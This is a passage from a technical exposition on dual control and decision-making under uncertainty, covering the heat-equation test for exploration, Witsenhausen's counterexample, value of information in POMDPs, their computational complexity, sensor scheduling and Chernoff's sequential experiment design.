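so if M is 3, the sensor is always exact. (Derpich and Yüksel choose the final cost so that the same rule is best at every step.) No controller with this sensor can do better than one that sees the state everywhere, and the certainty-equivalent rule does equally well, so it is optimal. A violent push would send the state out of range and make the estimate worse, which is why the original condition fails.

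The weaker condition is hard to use because the set must contain an optimal policy, and the engineer usually doesn't know one yet. In the example, a comparison with full visibility shows that it does. In other problems, the engineer would need another argument that good policies stay within a certain region.

### The heat-equation test

In the model y = θu + e, every nonzero action reduces the variance P of the belief about θ, so there is always a dual effect in the sense of Bar-Shalom and Tse. This does not settle whether the agent should take the effect into account. In their paper on the dual effect, Wang and colleagues look at the expected cost-to-go instead of the estimation error. If the action does not affect the expected cost-to-go, learning gives no reason to depart from the action that is best now.

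Let η be the amount of variance that an action removes. The new variance is P − η, and the new mean is m + √η·w, where w is a standard normal variable. For small η, expanding J to second order in the change in m and first order in the change in P gives

expected J(m′, P′) − J(m, P) ≈ η (½ ∂²J/∂m² − ∂J/∂P)

The movement of the mean contributes the first term in the bracket, and the reduction in variance contributes the second. They cancel when

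∂J/∂P = ½ ∂²J/∂m²

This is the heat equation, which describes heat spreading along a rod, with P in place of time and m in place of position. Assuming J is smooth and grows no faster than some power of m, Wang and colleagues prove that the action has no effect on the expected cost-to-go, at any belief and for reductions of any size, if and only if J satisfies the equation everywhere.

The difference between the two sides, ∂J/∂P − ½ ∂²J/∂m², is the marginal value of information, which is how much the expected cost-to-go falls per unit of variance removed.

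- For J = m² + P, the left side is 1 and the right side is half of 2, also 1. The difference is zero and there is no reason to explore, in agreement with the identity for m² + P in the discussion of belief updates.
- For J = P, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0. Each unit of variance removed now saves one unit of future cost.

The second case arises in a real decision problem. Suppose the agent wants its action to match θ and pays (u − θ)² each time, with two decisions to make. The expected cost of one decision is (u − m)² + P. At the last decision the agent chooses u = m and expects to pay P, so J = P is the cost-to-go it faces when making the first. It should then minimise

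(u − m)² + P + P / (1 + Pu²)

When m and P both equal 1, the certainty-equivalent action is 1 and the expected total loss is 1.5. The best action is about 1.2, which lowers the expected total loss to 1.45. It increases the immediate loss by 0.04 but reduces the later loss by 0.09.

Wang and colleagues also show how to split any suitable J into a neutral part, which gives no reason to explore, and a remainder, which contains the whole incentive to explore. As P shrinks to zero, θ becomes known and J approaches a limit φ(θ). The neutral part is the expected value of φ(θ) under the current belief. It always satisfies the heat equation, because new observations don't, on average, change the agent's estimate of a fixed quantity. If J is the true optimal cost-to-go, the neutral part is the agent's expectation of a fully informed agent's cost, and the remainder is the expected extra cost of not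 knowing θ.

For J = m² + λP, the neutral part is m² + P and the remainder is (λ − 1)P. In a numerical study, Wang and colleagues combined this J with the matching cost above and searched a grid of 2,001 actions between −6 and 6 for the best one at each belief. With λ = 1, the best action was the certainty-equivalent one everywhere. Except where m is zero, the best action was larger in magnitude with λ = 2 and smaller with λ = 0.5. At m = P = 1, it was about 1 for λ = 1, about 1.2 for λ = 2 and about 0.86 for λ = 0.5.

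They repeated the study with the fourth power of the error as the cost. The neutral part is then the expected value of θ⁴, which is m⁴ + 6m²P + 3P², and they added βP². As before, exploration was positive for β = 1, zero for β = 0 and negative for β = −1. They chose these functions by hand, so the studies check the formulas but don't measure how much exploration is worth in an actual control problem.

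An exact optimal cost-to-go in this model cannot produce a preference for learning less, such as the one at λ = 0.5, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned. An approximate one can, so an engineer who replaces J with a convenient formula could run this check to find out whether the formula makes the controller avoid information by mistake.

The test applies to one decision at a time, so showing that certainty-equivalent control is optimal throughout requires applying it at every stage. It also assumes that the certainty-equivalent action minimises the immediate expected cost. This is true of matching θ but not of steering the shaft to zero, where cautious control gives a lower immediate cost. Satisfying the heat equation is sufficient for certainty equivalence but not necessary. For example, if J = −P and m = 0 in the matching problem, the future cost is lowest when the agent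 learns nothing. This happens at u = 0, which is also the certainty-equivalent action.

### Witsenhausen's counterexample

So far there has been one controller that remembers everything it has seen and done. In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen showed how much depends on this, using a problem with only two decisions:

x₁ = x₀ + u₁

y = x₁ + v

cost = k²u₁² + (x₁ − u₂)²

The starting position x₀ is normal with mean zero and variance σ², and the sensor noise v is normal with variance 1. The first controller observes x₀ exactly but incurs a penalty for moving it. The second controller incurs no penalty for acting but observes only y, not x₀ or u₁. The two controllers' rules can be chosen together in advance.

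The system is linear, the cost is quadratic and the noise is normal. If the two controllers shared their information, the first would do nothing and the second would cancel x₀ exactly, at a total cost of zero. *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (Zhu and Başar, 2026) uses this comparison to show that the whole cost comes from how the information is divided.

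Witsenhausen's second controller can't subtract u₁, whereas an agent running a Kalman filter knows its own actions and can subtract their effects. The way the first controller moves the state therefore affects how well the second can estimate it, so the first can communicate with the second by moving the state.

The standard parameters are k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If both controllers use linear rules, the first one multiplies x₀ by some factor α, and the expected total is

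k²(1 − α)²σ² + α²σ² / (1 + α²σ²)

The minimum is 0.96. Two quite different rules reach it, one that keeps about 96% of x₀ and one that keeps about 4%.

Witsenhausen's nonlinear rule does much better. The first controller moves the state to 5 if x₀ is positive and to −5 if it is negative. These positions are ten noise standard deviations apart, so the second controller almost never confuses them and has very little error. Nearly all of the cost comes from the first move. Lu and Li (2026), in *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, recomputed the total as 0.404.

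Later searches found better nonlinear rules. Kron, Gattami and colleagues (2012), in *Iterative Source–Channel Coding Approach to Witsenhausen's Counterexample*, reached 0.166925, the lowest value at the time. Tseng and Tang lowered the record slightly in 2017. Tseng (2019), in *A Generic Solver for Unconstrained Control Problems with Integral Functional Objectives*, came very close to that record with a faster method, obtaining 0.166897.

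| First controller's rule | Expected total cost |
|---|---|
| Move the state to zero | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0.962 |
| Best linear rule | 0.96 |
| Witsenhausen's two positions | 0.404 |
| Best known rule | about 0.1669 |

As of late 2026, nobody has found the exact optimum for these parameters. Zhu and Başar prove that an optimal set of rules exists for two controllers or any longer chain. Lu and Li determine when linear rules are optimal. If σ is at most ½, linear rules are optimal for every k. For larger σ, they are optimal when k is at or above a threshold that rises towards 2 as σ grows, and a single equation then determines α. At σ = 5 the threshold is about 1.98, far above the standard k of 0.2.

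Lu and Li prove that, below the threshold, the optimal first rule is nonlinear and the ratio x₁/x₀ does not converge as x₀ grows, so no formula made of finitely many polynomial, exponential or logarithmic pieces can describe the rule exactly. They conjecture that this will make it hard to construct the optimum or prove a matching lower bound. An approximate rule could still perform very close to the optimum, because the theorem rules out exact formulas of this kind but does not limit how well an approximation can perform.

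Improving the two rules in turn does not reliably find the optimum either. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, derive two coupled integral equations for a pair of rules that neither controller could improve alone. The best linear pair has this property at the standard parameters, but its cost is almost six times that of the best known pair. Longer chains are harder still. With three controllers, Zhu and Başar found three separate local minima in one case, even after restricting the signalling controllers to linear rules.

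### A checklist for a new problem

1. Write down who acts and what each controller knows. If a later controller lacks information that an earlier one used, the single-controller results above do not apply, and even the best linear rules may be poor.
2. Write the estimation error after one step and see whether u cancels. It cancels when the action enters as an added term with a known coefficient and the sensor is linear with noise that does not depend on the action. It generally fails to cancel when the action multiplies an unknown, changes the noise or moves the state to where the sensor works better or worse.
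3. If u cancels, look at the dynamics and the cost. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, use certainty-equivalent control. With another cost, the filter is still independent of the actions, but the control rule may need a safety margin.
4. If u does not cancel, check whether it would cancel under every policy worth considering, as with the sensor of limited range. This requires a reason to believe that an optimal policy is among them.
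5. Otherwise, compare the expected cost-to-go after the certainty-equivalent action with its value after somewhat larger and smaller actions. For y = θu + e, compute ∂J/∂P − ½ ∂²J/∂m². A positive value everywhere means that information will reduce later costs, and the agent then has to weigh that saving against the immediate cost of a more informative action.

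## Solving small problems exactly

The agent has to solve the cost-to-go equation over its beliefs to weigh an informative action's later benefit against its immediate penalty. For a few small problems, this takes a page of algebra or a short computation.

### How the equation prices information

Let the hidden state x have finitely many values, and let c(x, u) be the cost of action u in state x. With n decisions left, the cost-to-go is

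Jₙ(b) = minimum over u of { sum over x of b(x) c(x, u) + sum over y′ of p(y′ | b, u) Jₙ₋₁(b′) }

Here p(y′ | b, u), the denominator of Bayes' rule, is the probability of observing y′ given the current belief b and action u. The recursion is the Bellman equation over belief states, and the agent solves it backwards from the last decision.

If there is no last decision, the usual approach is to multiply each period's future cost by a discount factor α between 0 and 1. The same function J then appears on both sides of the equation. *Value iteration* starts from a guess, such as J = 0 everywhere, and repeatedly replaces J with the right-hand side. When costs are bounded, each pass multiplies the largest error by at most α. With α = 0.5, twenty passes reduce it by a factor of at least a million.

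The equation contains no reward for learning. But suppose the hidden quantity is fixed, so that the belief changes only through observation. The expected future cost after action u is then

Jₙ₋₁(b) − [Jₙ₋₁(b) − expected value of Jₙ₋₁(b′)]

The bracket is the *value of information* of the action, the amount by which expected future cost falls because the agent will see y′ before acting again. It has the same units as the present cost, so there is no need to decide how many units of cost a unit of knowledge is worth. Some learning algorithms do require that decision because they give a bonus to options with uncertain results. Klenske and Hennig (2015), in *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these methods do not model how actions change future beliefs. They consider this most serious when a system runs only once, since the controller cannot count on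 returning to a known state after a bad experiment.

In a small example with two hidden states, a machine is faulty with probability p and otherwise sound, and its owner has one batch left to make. Running the machine costs 3 if it is faulty and nothing if it is sound, and replacing it first costs 1 in either case. The owner should replace it when p is above one third, and the expected cost is the smaller of 3p and 1.

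An owner who inspects the machine before deciding replaces it only if it is faulty, at an expected replacement cost of p. The value of the inspection is therefore min(3p, 1) − p. It is largest, at 2/3, when p = 1/3 and the owner would otherwise be indifferent between running and replacing the machine. If the inspection costs 0.4, it is worthwhile when p is between 0.2 and 0.6. At p = 0.1 the owner is still unsure about the machine, but an inspection would save only 0.2 on average.

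### Why free information does not hurt

Plotted against p, the owner's cost without an inspection rises in a straight line and then stays flat. This makes it *concave*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on the graph never passes above the graph.

The cost-to-go is a concave function of the belief in every finite problem. A complete plan specifies a first action and what to do after each possible series of observations. If the plan's expected cost is C(x) when the true state is x, then its expected cost under the belief b is the sum of b(x)C(x) over all states. This sum is linear in b, so it is a straight line in p when there are two states and a plane when there are more. The best achievable cost at each belief is the minimum over all plans, and the minimum of a set of linear functions is concave.

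A free observation replaces the belief b by one of several possible beliefs b′, whose average is b. For a concave function, the average of the values is at most the value at the average, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. So

expected value of J(b′) ≤ J(b)

and the observation cannot raise expected cost. The agent could, after all, simply ignore what it saw. The guarantee holds only on average, as a noisy reading may well lead to a worse action on a particular day.

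It also depends on the agent having the right probabilities. Suppose p is 0.1 and the owner hires an inspector whose verdicts seem infallible but are coin tosses. Without the inspector, the owner runs the machine at an expected cost of 0.3. With the inspector, the owner pays 1 for a replacement half the time and runs the machine the other half, for an expected cost of 0.65.

The argument can also fail when there is a second agent. Two farmers might plan to sign an agreement before the season that whoever has the better harvest will compensate the other. If a reliable forecast of both harvests comes out before they sign, the farmer with good prospects will refuse, and both lose the insurance they wanted. Either farmer would be no worse off receiving the forecast in secret, since that farmer could ignore it and still sign, so the harm comes from how the other farmer responds to the forecast.

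### A gain of unknown sign

Suppose a gain θ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. In each period the agent chooses u, sees

y = θu + e

and pays (θu − 1)². The noise e is normal with mean zero and variance σ², which is 1 to begin with. The agent wants θu to equal 1, like someone turning an unmarked dial to move a pointer one step to the right. An agent that knew θ would choose u = θ and pay nothing. (The agent sees y but not the cost, which would give the sign away after any nonzero action.)

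Because θ² is always 1, the expected cost is u² − 2mu + 1, where m is the current mean of θ. The myopic action, which considers only the present period, is u = m, and its expected cost is 1 − m². At even odds m is zero, so the myopic agent does nothing and incurs a cost of 1. It then observes only noise, so its belief stays at even odds and it does nothing in every later period, an extreme case of incomplete learning. Certainty-equivalent control gives no guidance here, because it treats θ as equal to its mean of zero, and if θ were zero every action would have the same cost.

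To find out what a nonzero action would teach, compare the likelihoods of y under the two signs. They are proportional to

exp(−(y − u)² / 2σ²) for θ = +1

exp(−(y + u)² / 2σ²) for θ = −1

and their ratio is exp(2uy/σ²). Starting from even odds, this ratio is also the new odds in favour of +1. The new mean is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which works out as

m′ = tanh(uy/σ²)

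where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Each later observation multiplies the odds by another factor of the same form.

If the agent probes with u = 0.5 and sees y = 1.2, the odds of a positive sign become exp(1.2), or 3.3 to 1, so its probability is 0.77 and m′ is 0.54. The best action for the next period alone is then 0.54, with an expected cost of 0.71 instead of 1.

Other observations would be more or less informative. Numerical integration over all of them gives an average next-period cost of 0.796, a saving of about 0.20. The probe itself raises the present cost from 1 to 1.25. It therefore loses 0.05 on balance if there is one later period and gains 0.16 if there are two. Larger probes compare as follows:

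| First action | Added cost now | Saving per later period | Net gain, one later period | Net gain, two | Net gain, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.55 | −0.45 | 0.10 | 0.65 |

The best probe grows with the number of periods that will benefit from it. The table underestimates the gains for two and three later periods because it assumes that the agent keeps the belief m′ from its first probe, when the later actions are no longer zero and provide further evidence.

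A general rule follows from making u small. Then tanh(uy/σ²) is close to uy/σ², and the expected value of y² is u² + σ², so

expected value of m′² ≈ u² / σ²

This is the saving in each later period, since the myopic cost is 1 − m′². The added cost now is u². With N later periods, the probe pays when Nu²/σ² is greater than u², that is, when

N > σ²

The size of the probe cancels, so small probes all pass or all fail this test. At N = σ² the two sides are equal only to this accuracy, and the neglected terms make probing a net loss. This is why no probe of any size is worthwhile when the variance is 1 and only one period remains.

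The rule covers a single probe. An agent that plans to keep learning can justify an experiment with fewer later periods. With a noise variance of 4, the rule requires five later periods, but three are enough if the agent also makes its second and third actions somewhat larger than the myopic ones.

Since θ is as likely to be negative as positive, a probe of −0.5 is as good as one of 0.5. When probing lowers the total expected cost, that cost therefore has a minimum on each side of zero and a local maximum at zero, the myopic action. A search that starts at zero and moves downhill in small steps would not move, because the slope there is zero.

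The value of knowing a sign also depends on how the system behaves when left alone. Bernhardsson (1989), in *Dual control of a first‐order system with two possible gains*, solved the Bellman equation numerically for

y′ = ay + θu + σe

where a is known and θ has one of two known values. For small a, the optimal controller did not probe at all. The range of situations in which it did probe widened as the system became more unstable. This is what one would expect, because disturbances fade without help when a is small, while in an unstable system they grow until the controller pushes the right way.

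### A gain of unknown size

If θ can be any number and the agent's belief about it is normal, the belief state consists of m and P. Economists were working on this problem by the early 1970s. Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, analysed a regression with an unknown slope, in which the decision maker must choose between keeping the outcome stable and experimenting to learn the slope. Experimentation was important when uncertainty about the slope was large.

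Easley and Kiefer (1988), in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*, studied an agent who discounts future rewards over an infinite horizon. They proved under general conditions that the agent's beliefs converge, though not necessarily to the truth. Kiefer and Nyarko (1989), in *Optimal Control of an Unknown Linear Process with Learning*, proved that both beliefs and actions converge for linear processes. Their proof doesn't restrict the prior to families such as the normal, which keep the same form after every update.

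This line of work showed that the discounted Bellman equation holds and that some optimal policy depends only on the current belief. But the proofs required actions from a bounded range and costs with an upper limit, which excludes the squared costs usual in control engineering. Wang and colleagues (2026) removed both restrictions in their simplified model.

They also solved an example numerically. The model is y = θu + e with noise variance 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, and each period costs

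(u − m)² + m² + 2P

This is the expected value of (u − θ)² + θ², which is the loss from the earlier matching problem plus a term that does not depend on the action. The exploiting action is again u = m.

The computer stored J at 121 values of m between −6 and 6 and 81 values of P between 0 and 10, with the P values packed more closely near zero. For each of these 9,801 beliefs it tried 401 actions between −8 and 8. Where an action led to a belief between grid points, it interpolated J. Value iteration began at J = 0 and was set to stop once a pass changed J by less than a millionth of 1 + m² + P at every grid point, or after 500 passes.

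The optimal action was close to m over much of the grid. When m was near zero and P was large, it differed from m by more than 0.1 and was larger in magnitude. There, the exploiting action is too small to reveal much, although there is a lot to learn. When m is far from zero, exploitation already produces strong evidence, and when P is small, there is little left to learn.

A short calculation gives a rough idea of where the region should begin. At m = 0, a probe u adds u² to the present cost. If the agent then uses u = m′ and learns nothing more, each later period costs less by P − P′, the variance that the probe removed. With a discount factor of 0.5, all the later periods together count as much as one undiscounted period. The probe therefore pays when

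P²u² / (1 + Pu²) > u²

For small u, this means P must be above 1. At P = 3, the best single probe is about 0.82, and it lowers the expected total cost from 12 to 10.7. Half of the original 12 is the θ² term, which no action can reduce. Further learning adds to the benefit, so the optimal policy can begin probing at a somewhat lower variance.

Wang and colleagues computed the numerical solution for their simplified model, in which w, the innovation divided by its standard deviation, is −1 or 1 with equal probability instead of normally distributed. The result is therefore not quite a solution of the original problem. One reason for the simplification is that, with a continuous w and a continuous range of actions, the minimum over actions can be so irregular as a function of the belief that its expected value is not properly defined. General theory can handle this but does not directly give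 the convergence results they wanted. When w has only two values, the expectation is the average of two numbers. A computer would in any case have to replace the normal distribution with a finite set of points.

The replacement keeps the mean and variance of w but not the rest of its distribution. For example, the average of w⁴ is 1 in the two-point model and 3 in the normal one. The rough calculation above gives the same result in both models because it uses only means and variances, but the true cost-to-go may depend on other features of the distribution. Wang and colleagues leave open how much the optimal costs and policies of the two models differ. Their convergence theorem also assumes that computational errors shrink to zero, whereas a fixed grid leaves some interpolation error however long the program runs. The computed region is therefore good evidence about where probing matters,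 but its exact boundary is unproven. Wang and colleagues compared the actions of the two policies but did not report how much cost the optimal one saves.

### Steering and learning at once

The agent controlling the motor of unknown strength has to both steer the shaft and learn the gain. Engineers call such a system an *integrator* because its position is the accumulated effect of all past inputs. Åström and Helmersson computed the optimal control law for this system in *Dual Control of an Integrator with Unknown Gain* (1986).

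The belief state has three numbers, the position y and the mean m and variance P of the gain. Åström, who explained the calculation at a 1985 seminar, reduced them to two ratios:

y/σ, the position relative to the noise

m/√P, the estimated gain relative to its own uncertainty

Changing the units of position or voltage changes the values of y, m and P but does not change either ratio. The optimal action, as a fraction of the certainty-equivalent voltage −y/m, therefore depends only on the two ratios. This fraction is always 1 for certainty-equivalent control. For cautious control it is m²/(m² + P), which is one half when the estimated gain equals its standard deviation. Cautious control is optimal when only one decision remains.

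With two decisions left, there is already no formula, as Klenske and Hennig explain using a similar system. The second action depends on the updated mean and variance, which are ratios involving the first action and the noise. The expected cost averages a still more complicated ratio over every possible gain and disturbance. This average has no closed form, so they estimated it by sampling. In the case they plotted, the expected cost had low points on both sides of zero, as in the unknown-sign problem.

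For longer horizons, Åström relied on numerical calculation and reported how the optimal law compares with the simpler ones:

- When the gain is well known, all three laws agree.
- When the shaft is far from its target, the optimal law is close to cautious control. Even a reduced correction is then a strong push, which teaches the controller a good deal.
- When the gain is poorly known and the shaft is only moderately off target, the optimal law uses more voltage than either of the others.

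The last case corresponds to the region of small m and large P in the 2026 example, because in both the ordinary correction would be too weak to reveal the gain. Åström also simulated a motor whose gain drifted over a tenfold range and changed sign halfway through. The controller had little difficulty, and switched between caution and probing as the gain passed through zero. A fixed rule of the form "voltage = constant × position" cannot handle an unknown sign, because any constant that steadies the shaft under one sign drives it away under the other.

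### Finite problems and their growing lists of plans

When states, actions and observations are all finite in number, no grid is necessary. The reason is again that each complete plan has a straight-line cost. For the machine, each plan is a pair of numbers, its cost if the machine is sound and its cost if it is faulty:

run: (0, 3)

replace: (1, 1)

inspect, then decide: (0.4, 1.4)

The cost-to-go is the lowest of the three lines 3p, 0.4 + p and 1, and the lowest line changes at p = 0.2 and p = 0.6. These three lines describe the solution at every possible belief. By contrast, the unknown-sign problem has a continuous range of actions and so infinitely many lines, whose lower edge is the smooth curve 1 − m².

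Smallwood and Sondik turned this observation into an algorithm in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), with machine maintenance as their example. They worked with payoffs instead of costs, so their function is convex rather than concave. *A corrected and improved computational scheme* (1991) fixed an error in the algorithm.

The algorithm builds plans backwards. A plan for n decisions consists of a first action and, for every observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining n − 1. If there are k plans for the remaining decisions, the lecture notes *Finite State Space Problems* (2009) give the number of new ones as up to

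(number of actions) × k^(number of observations)

With two actions and two observations, a single final cost vector gives 2 plans after one backward step, then 8, 128 and 32,768, and more than two billion after the fifth step. Many of these plans are useless because, whatever the value of p, some other plan has a lower expected cost. For example, an inspection that cost 0.7 would give the line 0.7 + p, but either 3p or 1 is lower at every p, so the program can delete it. Deleting such plans at every step makes the method usable, though it does not always prevent the explosion in their number. Special structure can sometimes avoid this growth altogether, as in problems with independent options that the Gittins index can solve.

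Over an infinite horizon, describing the optimal cost may take infinitely many lines. Sondik showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over the Infinite Horizon* (1978) that finitely many are enough for a class of policies called finitely transient. Sawaki and Ichikawa proved in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon* (1978) that when costs are discounted, finitely many lines or planes can always approximate the optimal cost to any chosen accuracy.

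### What no algorithm can promise

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis gave strong reasons to think that the lists of plans grow because the problem is hard, and not just because nobody has found a clever enough algorithm. If the agent can see the state, known methods find an optimal policy in polynomial time for finite horizons, discounted costs and long-run average costs. Polynomial time means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If the state is partly hidden, the finite-horizon problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for PSPACE-complete problems.

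Finding a nearly optimal policy can also be hard. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a policy within a constant factor, or a constant amount, of the best one. Some of these results are unconditional, while others assume that certain complexity classes are different, as most researchers believe.

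For infinite horizons there is a stronger result. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) that when an agent has only probabilistic information about the state and no fixed limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can always determine whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability. An agent that observes nothing can only choose its sequence of actions in advance, which is like choosing a string of symbols to feed into a machine that changes state at random. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can always decide whether such a machine accepts some string with high enough probability. The result also holds for partly hidden decision problems with total, average or discounted rewards.

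The result for the discounted case is compatible with Sawaki and Ichikawa's because approximating the optimal cost is a different problem from deciding whether it is below a given number. Suppose each period costs between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.5. Everything after the twentieth period adds less than 0.000002 to the total, so a program can compute the optimal cost to that accuracy by solving a finite problem. But it cannot always decide whether the optimal cost is below a given number, because if the two are equal, no approximation will be accurate enough to tell.

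These theorems all concern the hardest cases in a broad class, so they don't prevent us from solving the machine example or any other particular small problem exactly. In practice, size is the main limit. Lovejoy's 1991 review, *A Survey of Algorithmic Methods for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, found that exact methods could be applied only to the smallest models, although good approximations existed for some problems of realistic size.

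The numerical example of 2026 is also small, with only one unknown gain. Each pass through its grid takes about four million evaluations, which an ordinary computer can do easily. Describing a belief about two unknown gains takes two means, two variances and a covariance. With 100 grid points for each of these five numbers, the computer would have to store the cost-to-go at ten billion beliefs. Three unknown gains need nine numbers, far too many for a grid of this kind.

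Recent work has solved some larger systems exactly by changing the problem. *On Minimax Optimal Dual Control for Fully Actuated Systems* (2025) replaces the prior with an opponent that chooses both the disturbances and the unknown constants to do as much harm as possible. The controller tries to limit how strongly disturbances can affect the state. For systems whose inputs can directly push every part of the state, the paper solves the Bellman equation exactly, proving and generalising Vinnicombe's 2004 conjecture for systems with a single state variable. The optimal controller still tends to learn the unknown constants early for later use. However, its guarantee is for the worst case, and an engineer with a good prior might prefer a controller with a lower average cost. For most systems with several unknowns and an average-cost objective, the practical choice is an approximate controller.

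## Choosing which measurement to take

In some problems, the action only selects what the agent observes. An air-defence radar may be able to track only one aircraft at a time, and pointing it at one doesn't change where any of them fly. The only drawbacks of a measurement are then the resources it uses and the lost chance to measure something else. Researchers can therefore study the value of information separately from the harm of disturbing a system to get it.

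### Schedules fixed in advance

Suppose two unknown quantities have variances 1 and 4, and one sensor can read either of them with noise variance 1. By the Kalman variance formula, reading a quantity with variance P reduces that variance by P²/(P + 1). The reduction is 0.5 for the first quantity and 3.2 for the second, so an engineer who wants the smallest total variance should read the second. Its variance is then 0.8, and reading it again would remove only 0.36, so the engineer should read the first quantity next. These figures don't depend on the values the sensor returns, so the engineer can make both choices before taking any readings.

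Meier, Peschon and Dressler (1967) proved in *Optimal control of measurement subsystems* that this remains true when the engineer also controls the system, provided that the system is linear, the noise Gaussian and the cost quadratic. The choice of sensors affects only the measurement costs and the term LP from the linear-quadratic problem, which is the extra cost at each step of acting on an estimate. The best schedule minimises the sum of these. Finding it is a deterministic problem in which the variance is the state. The controller still needs the readings to steer the system, but the sensors can be chosen off-line, as Kreidl (2025) explains in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*.

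An earlier report by the same group, Peschon, Dressler and colleagues (1966), in *Research on the Design of Adaptive Control Systems*, works through an example with the system

x′ = 0.9x + u + w

and a sensor of noise variance 1. The controller may measure at only two of the four times 0, 1, 2 and 3. If there are no disturbances, it should measure at times 0 and 1, because what it learns stays useful and is worth having early. The error terms then add up to 0.95, against 1.09 for measuring at times 0 and 2. If the disturbances have variance 2, knowledge goes out of date quickly and the second measurement should wait until time 2. This gives a total of 4.0, against 4.5 for measuring at times 0 and 1.

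Drift also changes the problem with two quantities. If the quantities are fixed, each new reading removes less variance than the last one of the same quantity, and an engineer who pays for readings will eventually stop. If they drift, the variance of each rises, here by 1 at every step before the sensor takes its reading. If the sensor always reads the second quantity, that quantity's variance settles at 0.62, but the variance of the first grows without limit. If the sensor alternates, the total variance settles at 2.46, with 0.73 for the quantity just read and 1.73 for the other.

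Strict alternation is less suitable when the quantities drift at different rates. If the variance of the first rises by only 0.1 per step, alternation gives an average total of 1.64. Reading the first quantity at every third or fourth step, and the second at the other steps, lowers the average to about 1.51. *Optimal Sensor Scheduling for Multiple Linear Dynamical Systems* (2016) considers several systems that share a channel carrying one report at a time. Delays matter more there because a system's error covariance grows exponentially while no report arrives from it.

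The best schedule also depends on how the engineer combines the targets' errors. *Stochastic Sensor Scheduling via Distributed Convex Optimization* (2014) minimises the error of the worst-tracked target instead of the sum of all the errors.

The best schedule can be computed in advance, but it is hard to find. With two sensors and 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ possible schedules, and the general problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no method that is both fast and always exact. Maity, Hartman and Baras (2021), in *Sensor Scheduling for Linear Systems*, first solve an easier problem in which the engineer may design an ideal sensor for each step. The solution gives a path for the covariance to follow, and a second algorithm chooses among the real sensors to keep the covariance close to that path.

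### When the next test depends on the last result

In the linear-Gaussian case, a measurement is equally informative whatever the true values are. This doesn't hold when an agent has to decide which of several hypotheses is true, because the best test then depends on which hypothesis is currently most probable.

Suppose a technician has to decide whether a machine is sound, has fault A or has fault B. Test A gives a normally distributed reading with variance 1, whose mean is 1 if fault A is present and 0 otherwise. Test B does the same for fault B. If the machine appears to have fault A, the technician should repeat test A, which distinguishes fault A from both alternatives. If the machine appears to be sound, the technician needs both tests, since either fault could still be present.

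Herman Chernoff published a general procedure for such problems in 1959. It measures how well an experiment e separates a state θ from an alternative φ by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*:

D(θ, φ, e) = average of log [p(y | θ, e) / p(y | φ, e)] when θ is true

The divergence D is the average amount by which one observation raises the log odds of θ against φ. After n observations, the odds of φ against θ have typically fallen by a factor of about exp(nD). For two normal distributions with variance 1 and means a distance d apart, D is d²/2, so in the example the divergence between each test's readings with and without its fault is 0.5.

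Chernoff (1973), in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments*, describes the procedure as follows:

1. Find the state θ that makes the data so far most likely.
2. Choose the experiment for which the smallest D(θ, φ, e), over all states φ that would call for a different decision, is as large as possible. The choice may be random, with fixed probabilities for the available experiments.
3. Stop when the probability of a wrong decision is about as small as c, the cost of one observation measured in units of the loss from a wrong decision.

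When the machine appears sound, using only test A gives a smallest divergence of zero, because test A cannot rule out fault B. Choosing each test with probability one half gives a divergence of 0.25 against each fault. If test B were more sensitive, with a mean of 2 when its fault is present, its divergence would be 2. The technician should then use test A 80% of the time, which gives 0.4 against each fault. The weaker test needs more repetitions because the technician cannot decide until the alternative that is hardest to exclude has been ruled out.

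Let I(θ) be the value achieved in the second step when θ is the true state. The odds of every alternative must fall to about c, which takes about log(1/c)/I(θ) observations. The expected total cost is therefore roughly

c log(1/c) / I(θ)

With c = 0.001 and the two equally sensitive tests, testing takes about 28 observations for a sound machine and about 14 for a faulty one.

Chernoff proved that, as c approaches zero, the ratio of this cost to the lowest possible cost approaches one. A procedure can do better in one state only if its cost in some other state is larger by an order of magnitude. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) restates the lower bound behind this result and notes that the proof uses only the fact that a correct decision in one state is an error in states where a different decision is correct. The original theorem covered finitely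 many states, and Albert (1961) extended it to infinitely many in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*.

The guarantee applies to long experiments with very small error probabilities. In short ones, the procedure can waste observations because it gives as much weight to a best guess from three observations as to one from three hundred. In *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968) compared the procedure with a rule by Box and Hill that approximately maximises the expected reduction in entropy. According to Chernoff's account of their simulations, the Box–Hill rule did better both at finding the one odd coin in a group and at matching three known means to three populations when the error probability was about 5%. Chernoff also acknowledged that the theory neglects costs of order c, which may not be much smaller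 than c log(1/c). At c = 0.001, c log(1/c) is only 6.9 times c.

Mukherjee, Tripathy and Nowak (2020), in *Chernoff Sampling for Active Testing and Extension to Active Regression*, put a bound on the cost of the early stage. Up to constants, and apart from a term that vanishes as the permitted error shrinks, their limit on the expected number of observations is

log J / D₁ + log(J/δ) / D₀

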